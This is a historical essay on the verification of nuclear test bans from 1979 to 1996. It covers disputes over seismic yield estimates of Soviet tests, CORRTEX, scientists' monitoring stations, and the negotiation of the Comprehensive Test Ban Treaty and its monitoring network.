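In 1979 the Americans proposed putting one of their seismic stations in the Russian city of Obninsk without waiting for the rest of the agreement. The Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan and the United States had restricted technology exports, so the US government decided it could not supply the seismograph.

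The Acronym Institute blames the collapse of the talks on changes of government in the United States and Britain, but the dates only partly support this. Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in May 1979, but Ronald Reagan did not become president until January 1981, after the talks had stopped. His election better explains why they never restarted.

In July 1982 Reagan decided not to resume talks on a complete test ban. The previous six administrations had all declared a complete ban their goal. His administration still called it a "long-term objective" in a policy statement that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, but said the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. It also made a ban depend on deep arms cuts, much better verification and a better balance of conventional forces. Some seismologists argued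 in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that monitoring was already good enough to police a full ban.

### How a legal test could look like 490 kilotons

Almost as soon as the 150-kiloton cap took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. Carter's officials protested in private, and the Soviet government denied the charge.

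The largest Soviet tests under the cap had a seismic magnitude of about 6.1, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). To convert that to a yield, analysts needed a formula, and theirs came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give two published formulas for well-contained nuclear explosions, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

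Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

For a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Kazakhstan formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons, which is within the normal margin of error for a legal test.

Officials in the 1980s did not have the Kazakhstan formula, which seismologists published in 1992, after the Soviet Union had released the yields of some of its tests. They had to start from Nevada and subtract a correction for the difference between the two sites. Their exact constants were secret, but the published Nevada formula shows how much depended on the correction:

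| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.1 | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| none | 490 |
| 0.2 | 280 |
| 0.35 | 180 |
| 0.45 | 140 |

An error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third. The US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977. With that value, these formulas would have given an estimate of about 265 kilotons for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

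The difference comes from the hot rock deep under Nevada, which weakens body waves. American analysts had evidence of the problem as early as 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

Surface waves offer an independent check because they largely avoid the hot rock. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet explosions. Body waves, converted with the Nevada formula, gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. To make the two estimates agree, Evernden and Marsh had to subtract 0.35 from the body-wave magnitude for tests at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet site in the Arctic, and 0.45 for tests in Kazakhstan.

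Hot rock also slows body waves, so their arrival times provide another way to estimate the correction. Soviet bulletins had for decades published the arrival times of earthquake waves at a station near the Kazakhstan site, and these also indicated a correction of 0.45. Surface waves can give a wrong estimate when an explosion releases stress already stored in the rock, but this would not affect the arrival times. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that 0.2 was too small.

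According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific panel deliberately chose a low value so it could be fairly sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. A cautious analyst might well prefer to err in that direction, but the choice made false accusations much more likely, and officials later presented the results as evidence of cheating. Evernden and Marsh say the government set the value by "bureaucratic fiat" and never gave its reasons.

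Conservative critics suspected that the correction was politically motivated. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and had thereby made tests that appeared to be 300 kilotons legal. The timing counts against this, because the Longshot test had exposed the problem more than a decade earlier and Defense Department studies had demonstrated it in the early 1970s, before any treaty set a yield threshold.

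Scientists still disagreed about the exact figures. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives another formula for part of the Kazakhstan test site, 4.48 + 0.79 log Y, which converts a magnitude of 6.1 to about 110 kilotons. More recently, Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, fitted a new formula to the announced yields of Soviet civil explosions.

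### "Likely" violations

The Reagan administration made the accusation public, telling Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the Threshold Treaty. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but international law forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not ratify.

Apart from the high magnitudes, the main evidence was a change in the pattern of Soviet testing. In the late 1970s the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew from a magnitude of about 5.8 to about 6.2. If the first tests under the cap had been close to 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been far above it. But nobody outside the Soviet Union knew whether the first tests had been that large. Before 1976 the Soviet Union had held its largest tests at Novaya Zemlya, and it may have moved that work to Kazakhstan.

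The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole record instead of single tests. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. Measurement error would produce this result, because if a country often tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of those tests will have estimates slightly above it. Statisticians at the Livermore weapons laboratory also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

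Estimates for the largest tests varied more. One set of calculations, which the Office reproduces, put the six largest in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons, with an average of 150. Evernden and Marsh, who also rejected the charge of cheating, got an average of about 175 for several large tests after 1978, even with a correction of 0.45. They thought small errors in the formula or an unusual type of rock might explain the excess. The seismic record therefore could not prove that every Soviet test was legal, but it fitted a 150-kiloton limit far better than testing at two or three times that size.

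Administration officials also made the uncertainty sound worse than it was. They said seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told the Senate in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons could therefore be as large as 300. They did not explain how unlikely this was. More than half the measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less.

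The Office of Technology Assessment put the chance at about one in 1,600 for two such tests in a row and about one in 64,000 for three. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the errors are random. If the correction for geology were too large, every Soviet test would look smaller than it was, and a cheat could exploit that repeatedly. The solution was to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield, a step the 1974 treaty had put off until ratification.

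In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He gave this as the reason for calling violations likely, although being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation. In February 1990 the Bush administration used softer language, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

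### The moratorium and the scientists' stations

On 6 August 1985, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. It still carried out 61 underground explosions between 1984 and 1987, only one fewer than the United States. The pause may therefore have changed the timing of Soviet tests more than their number.

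The moratorium put pressure on Reagan in Congress. In February 1986 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 148 to ask him to resume talks on a complete ban and to send the two older treaties to the Senate. In August it voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, as long as the Soviet Union kept to the same limit and accepted American monitoring.

Shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik that October, the House dropped the one-kiloton measure in return for Reagan's promise to submit the older treaties to the Senate. The administration thus used a weaker limit, a 150-kiloton cap that both countries already observed, to head off a much stricter one. The stricter measure might have failed anyway, since the House could not enact it alone.

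On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near the main test site in each country, something governments had failed to do since 1958. American and Soviet scientists would run the stations together and publish the data. The first American equipment was soon operating around the test site in Kazakhstan.

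The Soviet Union also set off chemical explosions of known size for the visitors to record. Khalturin and colleagues list three from September 1987. Two 9-ton charges produced magnitudes of about 3.1, but a 20-ton charge blew out of the ground and produced a magnitude of only 2.7, which shows how much the signal depends on how the explosive is buried. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a recording of a 10-ton blast made 255 kilometres away. The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

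In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea while its officials were telling Congress that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. In April 1988 IRIS, a group of American universities, joined the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy in a programme that planned about 20 stations. Hansen, Ringdal and Richards (1990) found that stations inside and outside the Soviet Union gave consistent measurements of the relative sizes of Soviet tests.

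None of these stations was set up under a treaty. They filled a gap that the Threshold Treaty had left. Both the stations and the worldwide data exchange that the Group of Scientific Experts was planning in Geneva would be useful for monitoring a complete ban. The stations are therefore weak evidence that one legal limit leads to the next. Better relations and persistent scientists seem to have mattered more.

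### The cable against the seismograph

Reagan wanted to renegotiate the verification rules to rely on a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The Peaceful Explosions Treaty already allowed observers to use a similar instrument, but only at some civil explosions.

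The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for seismology. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, supported the administration's view that distant seismographs were not accurate enough to verify the treaty. But the government's figure for CORRTEX was based on four trials in Nevada and applied only to tests above 50 kilotons in kinds of rock that American engineers already knew.

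The cable also had its own sources of error. If surveyors misjudged its distance from a 150-kiloton explosion by one metre, the estimate would be wrong by about 50 kilotons. Results depended on which few milliseconds of data the analysts used. For a 62-kiloton American test called Piledriver, one interval gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower interval gave an average of 60, but analysts needed experience with that kind of rock to know to use it.

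Seismologists could reduce their own uncertainty by combining different kinds of wave. If several methods have the same uncertainty factor K and their errors are independent, then:

combined factor = K^(1/√n), where n is the number of methods

Combining three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought American seismologists could already achieve a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large Soviet tests, and 1.3 if they could calibrate the site. Soviet seismologists told American colleagues that they achieved 1.2 at the site. At a hearing in June 1988, administration witnesses called the Office's study "flawed". They gave no technical evidence, even after the committee asked for it, and the chairman criticised them in a foreword to the published transcript.

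CORRTEX works only when the host country announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret explosion and is useless for monitoring a complete ban.

The Soviet government accepted CORRTEX anyway. In July 1987 it proposed that each country measure a test at the other's site with both cables and seismographs. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that, after the moratorium failed to change Reagan's position, Moscow had wanted "not to offend" him while it sought cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect that Soviet weapon designers welcomed CORRTEX as a distraction from a full ban, but they offer no direct evidence.

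American and Soviet teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988 to prepare the Joint Verification Experiment. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, with several dozen Soviet scientists present, and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

According to press reports, the CORRTEX cables measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, estimated 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the yield the Americans had planned. TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the test had clearly been below the threshold.

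Both methods had performed as expected, because 163 is within a factor of 1.3 of 140. The experiment showed that cable measurements, like seismic ones, can make a legal test look illegal. If a Soviet test had produced the same reading, American officials might well have added it to their list of likely violations.

The explosion in Kazakhstan mattered more to the dispute over Soviet compliance because it gave American analysts an independent measurement of a Soviet test. A later seismic estimate of its yield was about 112 kilotons. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests, which helped calibrate yield estimates for the site. The American government refused to publish these figures, although Soviet officials said they had no objection. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for their release and lost.

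In 1989 a Soviet journal published data on 96 past explosions, which gave outside scientists some of the information they needed. Seismologists could compare the announced yields of four of the more recent explosions with estimates from recordings made in Norway. All four estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the announced yield, the accuracy that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. Four tests are a small sample, but the result is encouraging for seismology because the Norwegian station recorded only weak signals from thousands of kilometres away.

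### How much accuracy was enough?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher's 1999 book, also called *The Politics of Verification*, examines the long argument over checking a test ban and treats verification as a political problem as well as a technical one. Instruments can reduce uncertainty, but people who disagree about a treaty's value or the other side's intentions will also disagree about how much uncertainty to accept.

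The Office of Technology Assessment makes a similar point by comparing a treaty to an agreement that two countries will stay on their own sides of a frozen river. The thickness of the ice is a technical question, but how thin it must be to deter a crossing depends on how deep the water is and how much there is to gain on the far bank. A monitoring system can likewise be good enough to deter a country that expects to gain little from cheating, but too weak to deter one that expects to gain more.

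The American standard changed a good deal between 1974 and 1987. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor of two under a looser definition, equal to about 2.5 on the later scale. They reasoned that the United States would notice a series of illegal tests, and that a single one would bring little military benefit. Both countries also had time to test large warheads before the cap took effect. The director of Livermore told the Senate in 1987 that tests just before the deadline had provided enough data for the warheads of the new American MX and Trident II missiles. His laboratory assumed that Soviet designers had done the same.

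Reagan's officials demanded an uncertainty factor of 1.3. They argued that most warheads on Soviet long-range missiles by then yielded around 500 kilotons, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would be more useful than it had been in 1974. That could justify a stricter standard, but it doesn't explain the choice of 1.3. Many experts thought the administration had chosen that figure because CORRTEX was supposed to achieve it. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that governments should decide how much accuracy they need before they choose an instrument.

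Van der Vink and Paine go further and describe the whole dispute as a delaying tactic. In their view, the agencies that judged whether a test ban was verifiable did not want one. Both writers also had a stake in the dispute. Paine worked for the NRDC, which had set up the stations in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their article is not an independent check on that study.

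Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban and had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limits of CORRTEX as an advantage, because the more time negotiators spent on a method that could not monitor a full ban, the easier it would be "to stave off demands" for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same. These accounts are strong evidence that some officials used verification to delay a ban, though others may have sincerely distrusted the Soviet Union and wanted better measurements.

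### Ratification

Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for both treaties in Washington on 1 June 1990. For weapon tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the protocols allowed each side to measure the yield with cables at the other's test site and record the explosion at seismic stations on the other's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, each side could send inspectors to examine the rock. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the protocols in a classified report of more than 100 pages.

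The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September. Its leaders had agreed beforehand to allow no amendments, and the resolution endorsed continued testing as well as negotiations towards a complete ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore vote for the same text. The Bush administration still insisted on a pause before any further limit.

The protocols did set a precedent. In 1976 the Soviet government had admitted observers only to certain civil explosions, but now it had agreed to let Americans bring drilling equipment to its weapon tests. Van der Vink and Paine criticized the dispute but thought this agreement gave negotiators a political basis for verifying a worldwide ban. The scientists' stations were closer to what such a ban would need, because they could also record unannounced tests.

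The two treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990. Since the cap had taken effect in 1976, the United States had carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The Soviet Union had already conducted its last test, at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October, so the United States never used its new treaty rights to measure a Soviet test.

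## 1990–1996: how a complete ban was agreed

The Threshold Treaty and the Peaceful Explosions Treaty had been in force for less than six years when states began signing the Comprehensive Test Ban on 24 September 1996. Earlier test limits supplied some of the ban's wording and a legal means of forcing a debate, but most of the political pressure came from the end of the Cold War, protests near the test sites, an amendment to an American spending bill, and the need to renew the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

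Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) follows the talks almost month by month. Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign until 1992 and then reported on the negotiations from Geneva, so she saw much of this history at first hand but was hardly neutral about how much the protests achieved.

### Using the 1963 treaty to seek a full ban

Non-nuclear states first sought a complete ban through the amendment clause of the Limited Test Ban. On 5 August 1988, the treaty's 25th anniversary, Indonesia, Mexico and four other states proposed extending it to underground tests. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, attributes the move to frustration with the nuclear powers' endless reasons for not starting negotiations. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, had recruited the six sponsors and spent the next two years persuading the required one-third of the treaty's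 parties to request a conference.

The conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, according to the United Nations' *Amendment Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon* (1991). The Soviet Union supported a full ban, but the United States and Britain each had a veto and made clear that they would block the amendment. The sponsors settled for asking the conference president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, to continue consultations and perhaps reconvene the meeting. This decision was procedural, so the vetoes did not apply, and it passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mostly from members of NATO.

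Britain later explained its vote by saying that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the best place to discuss testing (Hansard, *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 1991). That conference worked by consensus, so Britain and the United States could block a ban there too.

Johnson thinks the prospect of a second meeting gave Alatas and his allies useful leverage. That leverage can't have been strong, since neither government changed its policy until Congress intervened in 1992. The 1963 amendment clause let non-nuclear states put a full ban on the agenda, but the vetoes in the same clause kept them from getting any further.

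### The seismologists' trials

The Group of Scientific Experts had more influence on the final treaty. The Geneva disarmament conference set it up in July 1976 on a Swedish proposal. Its members, mostly seismologists, worked for 20 years, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). Non-nuclear states had pushed for the group partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. Because its task was technical, it could continue when political talks stopped. The group's 21st session, described in a Conference on Disarmament progress report (1986), took place while the United States was refusing to negotiate a ban.

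The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials. In 1984, stations exchanged basic measurements such as the arrival times of waves, and in 1991 they also exchanged full recordings. The third trial began in 1995 and came close to a working system, with a data centre in Virginia that became the model for the treaty's own. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper on the plans, calls this trial an "unprecedented global effort" to test rapid collection and processing of data under realistic conditions. By January 1996, the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR was already applying the trial's lessons, in *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), to the network that diplomats were negotiating.

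Some of the same people worked on both, including Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the design of the treaty's network. He had belonged to the group since 1976 and had taken part in the three-power talks of 1977–1980. This continuity shows the value of long technical preparation rather than a stepping-stone effect, because no test-ban treaty had created the group or obliged anyone to join it. Governments could have paid for the same preparation without any partial limits.

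### The moratoria

In February 1989 two underground tests near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas. Olzhas Suleimenov, a popular Kazakh poet, went on television to call for a march, and tens of thousands of people came. He named the movement Nevada–Semipalatinsk to link it with American protesters at the Nevada test site. Many credit the movement with forcing the Soviet government to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. Moscow then announced that it would close the Semipalatinsk site. The movement grew out of fear of contamination, which supports the argument that the Limited Test Ban had weakened protest by moving tests underground.

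On 5 October 1991, with the Soviet Union breaking up, Gorbachev declared a moratorium on nuclear testing. A leaked memorandum of February 1992 showed that Boris Yeltsin, now president of Russia, was willing to resume testing. Campaigners publicised the memorandum, and Yeltsin extended the moratorium.

President François Mitterrand announced a halt to French nuclear testing on 8 April 1992. His party had just done badly in regional elections, while the Greens, who opposed testing, had won almost 15 per cent of the vote. He was also rethinking French nuclear policy after the Cold War. Johnson suspects that Mitterrand expected the other powers to keep testing, which would have let him take credit for the halt and resume later.

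Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell drafted an amendment that halted American nuclear tests for nine months and set 30 September 1996 as the target date for a complete ban. Between the pause and that date, the government could seek approval for up to 15 tests, three of them British, but only as part of a plan to install safety or reliability improvements in warheads. This condition made testing more expensive, because the armed forces would have had to pay for the improvements and change how they handled the weapons. The United States could also resume testing if another state tested.

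Hatfield attached the text to two bills. Negotiators from the two houses dropped it from the defence bill, but it survived in a bill that funded energy and water projects. In September 1992 the Senate approved it by 55 votes to 40 and the House by 224 to 151. President George H. W. Bush opposed a test ban, but he could not veto a single clause, and the bill contained money for several states that mattered in the coming election, including his own, Texas, so he signed it. Britain, which tested in Nevada, already had a device in a shaft there.

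In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration insisted on waiting indefinitely before accepting any limits beyond those in the two older treaties. Congress overruled it two years later, for reasons unrelated to what those treaties had achieved.

Bill Clinton took office in January 1993, and his advisers disagreed over whether to resume testing. Some wanted a treaty that allowed explosions of up to one kiloton. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked for time to hear from the weapons laboratories and their critics, and concluded that further tests were unnecessary. On 3 July Clinton extended the moratorium, and in August the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a complete ban. China had not joined the moratoria and continued to test about twice a year.

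### The bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The talks opened in January 1994, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was nearing the end of its initial 25-year term. In 1995 its parties had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent. Other states could ask for something in return, and many of them had wanted a test ban longer than anything else. The treaty's 1990 review conference had already ended without a final document because the United States would not commit to negotiating a test ban.

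On 11 May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. As part of the same package, they agreed to complete a test ban "no later than 1996" and called on the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" until the ban entered into force. China exploded a nuclear device four days later. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests.

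The bargain turned the target date in the American law into an international promise, but once the extension was permanent, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to withhold it. Iran had warned them of this. The 1963 pledge to seek an end to all tests played a small part, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats it in its preamble. The pressure came from the fixed date by which the parties to that treaty had to decide on its extension, a decision that none of the test-limit treaties required.

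### From 500 tons to zero

At first the five nuclear powers did not want the ban to cover every explosion. They discussed in private which "activities not prohibited" they could continue, especially hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy. Johnson gives the limits that each was reported to favour in 1994:

| Government | Largest explosion it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
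|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | no official figure, but perhaps 500 tons if there was to be a limit |

The American figure came from a safety standard under which designers consider a warhead safe if an accidental blow has less than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain and France also wanted permission for occasional safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", but dropped the idea in April 1995. The United States had proposed letting countries leave the treaty easily after ten years, but withdrew the proposal in January 1995 after its allies objected.

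In June 1995 news leaked that the Pentagon was pressing for a threshold of 500 tons, below which tests would still be allowed. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had put seismographs in Kazakhstan, had shown that at 100 to 200 tons a laboratory can begin to study fusion, and so partly check new designs for the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. They also argued that a threshold would complicate verification, since preparations for a permitted experiment could look much like those for a forbidden test. Non-aligned states, already angry about the French and Chinese tests, now rejected any threshold.

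JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported on 4 August that explosions below a kiloton would add little to confidence in the safety of existing weapons. France was meanwhile facing demonstrations and boycotts of its wine. On 10 August its ambassador told the Geneva conference that France would accept a ban on all nuclear explosions. The next day, Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

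Johnson credits the protests and letter-writing campaigns with forcing the decision, while French diplomats have claimed credit for France. Protest probably explains the timing better than the choice of a zero-yield limit. The five governments had failed for 18 months to agree on a yield limit, and JASON's report gave Clinton technical grounds to overrule the Pentagon. France could also accept a zero limit because it was about to conduct its last tests, which would provide data for computer simulation. It carried out six, ending in January 1996.

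Britain followed in September 1995. The Russian government was furious that it had not been consulted and did not formally agree until May 1996. All five eventually accepted wording that Australia had proposed in March 1995, a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The phrase comes from the Limited Test Ban, though in 1994 the United States had thought it compatible with explosions of up to 1.8 kilograms. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. India proposed a definition in June 1995, but Western delegations preferred the Australian wording. Zero yield is therefore an interpretation that the governments put on record rather than an explicit term of the treaty.

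### Paying the laboratories again

Clinton's decision came with six conditions, again called safeguards. They resemble the promises that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had obtained from Kennedy:

| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Zero-yield decision, 1995 |
|---|---|
| An aggressive programme of underground tests | A programme to maintain weapons without nuclear explosions |
| Strong weapons laboratories | Modern, well-funded laboratories |
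| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | A basic capability to resume testing |
| Better monitoring of other countries | Research on monitoring, and better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes |
| No equivalent | Readiness to withdraw if officials could no longer vouch for a key weapon |

The American programme to maintain weapons without testing is called stockpile stewardship. Engineers take sample warheads apart, look for signs of ageing and replace worn parts. Physicists simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with records from past tests. They also conduct subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress a small amount of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments show how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure and are legal under a zero-yield ban.

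The US government had set up the stewardship programme in 1994 to persuade the weapons laboratories to give up testing. By 1995 the weapons scientists were divided. Some still wanted nuclear tests, while others were attracted by the stewardship money. Kennedy had promised more underground tests as part of his safeguards, which was an obstacle to a complete ban. Clinton's deal avoided that obstacle by funding work that could replace the tests.

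But the laboratories could continue some weapons development, and other governments objected. In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced plans for subcritical experiments in Nevada the following June. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva. The Indian politician Atal Bihari Vajpayee had told the United Nations a month earlier that using new technology to develop warheads after a ban would violate its spirit. The Americans replied that the treaty would still stop them from pursuing advanced new weapons, which was largely true of designs that needed testing.

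### China's civil explosions

China wanted the treaty to permit nuclear explosions for civil engineering and mining. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per person could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology. China offered strict international supervision and proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers could carry out such explosions. India suggested adding any country that had already conducted a "peaceful" explosion, which would have included India. This made the idea less attractive to both China and Pakistan.

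The Peaceful Explosions Treaty had also allowed supervised civil explosions. By 1996, however, both superpowers had abandoned their civil explosion programmes, and few delegations saw a benefit that justified the risk. Iran proposed allowing an explosion if four-fifths of the test ban's members agreed. Several delegations liked this at first because they thought nobody would ever win such a vote. The proposal lost support after campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use it to justify designing "peaceful" devices.

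In June 1996 Canada and China worked out a compromise. The treaty bans civil explosions, but a member can ask a review conference, normally held every ten years, to consider permitting them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and then the members would have to amend the treaty, again without opposition. This let China say that civil explosions might one day be allowed, though everyone else could be fairly confident that they never would be.

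### The treaty and its monitoring network

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, its official title, forbids members to carry out any nuclear explosion. They must also prevent explosions at any place under their control and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The Limited Test Ban had left each government to rely on its own instruments. The new treaty sets up an organisation in Vienna with an International Monitoring System of 321 stations:

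| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | The same waves, to help locate and identify an event |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air; 40 also sample noble gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound from explosions in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans, through 6 hydrophone stations and 5 on coasts or islands |

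Marshall and his colleagues designed the network to detect one-kiloton explosions at an affordable cost. They expected it to detect much smaller ones in practice, and Marshall had to assure delegates that one kiloton was a design standard and not a permitted yield. China wanted satellites, as well as sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations considered the satellites too expensive and feared that lightning would set off the sensors.

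After the choice of zero yield, Russia began to worry about secret tests well below a kiloton and asked for extra monitoring stations near the other powers' test sites. The United States agreed to move one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. In return, Russia dropped a plan to replace some radionuclide stations with three aircraft.

All the stations send their data to an international centre. The United States wanted the centre to process and distribute the data and leave the analysis to governments. Poorer countries objected that they could not analyse so much data, and Germany supported them. The centre therefore screens events by agreed criteria and helps governments that ask, but only the member states judge whether a country has broken the treaty.

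If an event still looks suspicious, any member can request an on-site inspection. The Soviet government had already let foreigners measure one of its tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, so it no longer objected to all inspectors. China, Pakistan and Israel now feared spying more than Russia did. Israel worried that hostile neighbours would demand access to its reactor at Dimona. The United States wanted fast inspections and a simple decision process, while China wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes. In August 1996 they settled on 30 votes. Members can support a request with their own satellite or seismic data as well as the network's, although China and Pakistan had opposed the use of members' own data.

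This ended the old argument over how many inspections a year were enough. A government that wants an inspection has to persuade 29 other Council members, or 30 if it has no seat there, instead of using up a quota.

### Why 44 states must ratify

The Limited Test Ban needed only the ratifications of its three original parties to take effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications, including those of the same three governments, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed 65 from any states. The Comprehensive Test Ban will take effect only 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains.

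Many delegations wanted an easier rule for the treaty's entry into force. Australia suggested requiring 60 ratifications and Japan 30, without naming particular countries. The United States wanted to require ratification by all five nuclear powers, with a conference that could waive other requirements if the treaty was delayed. Russia, China and Britain insisted on also requiring ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

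States supported the strict rule for different reasons. China did not want India to remain free to test after China had stopped. Britain saw the ban mainly as a way to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and thought it would fail without India, Israel and Pakistan. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Russia saw a chance to bring the three states under a legal restriction, and may have feared that China would stay out if India did. Pakistan supported the rule because of India, and Egypt because of Israel. Some diplomats suspected that the British defence ministry backed the rule in revenge for losing its test programme to the American moratorium.

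Russia may have been bluffing. Johnson cites a former State Department official who recalled a memo that Moscow sent to Washington at the height of the dispute. The memo reportedly proposed that, if the Geneva talks could not finish by September 1996, the five nuclear powers should sign a treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a ban without India. But few negotiators in Geneva knew of the memo.

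The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, put a strict rule for entry into force in his draft of 28 May 1996. It listed 37 states that had to ratify the treaty, each of which would host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. He later said he had meant the rule as a placeholder, but Russia declared it final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. On 20 June he proposed that if the treaty was not in force after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough unless a member called for a conference on the matter. The governments that wanted a strict rule rejected this at once. India then withdrew its stations from the monitoring network to avoid being put on the list.

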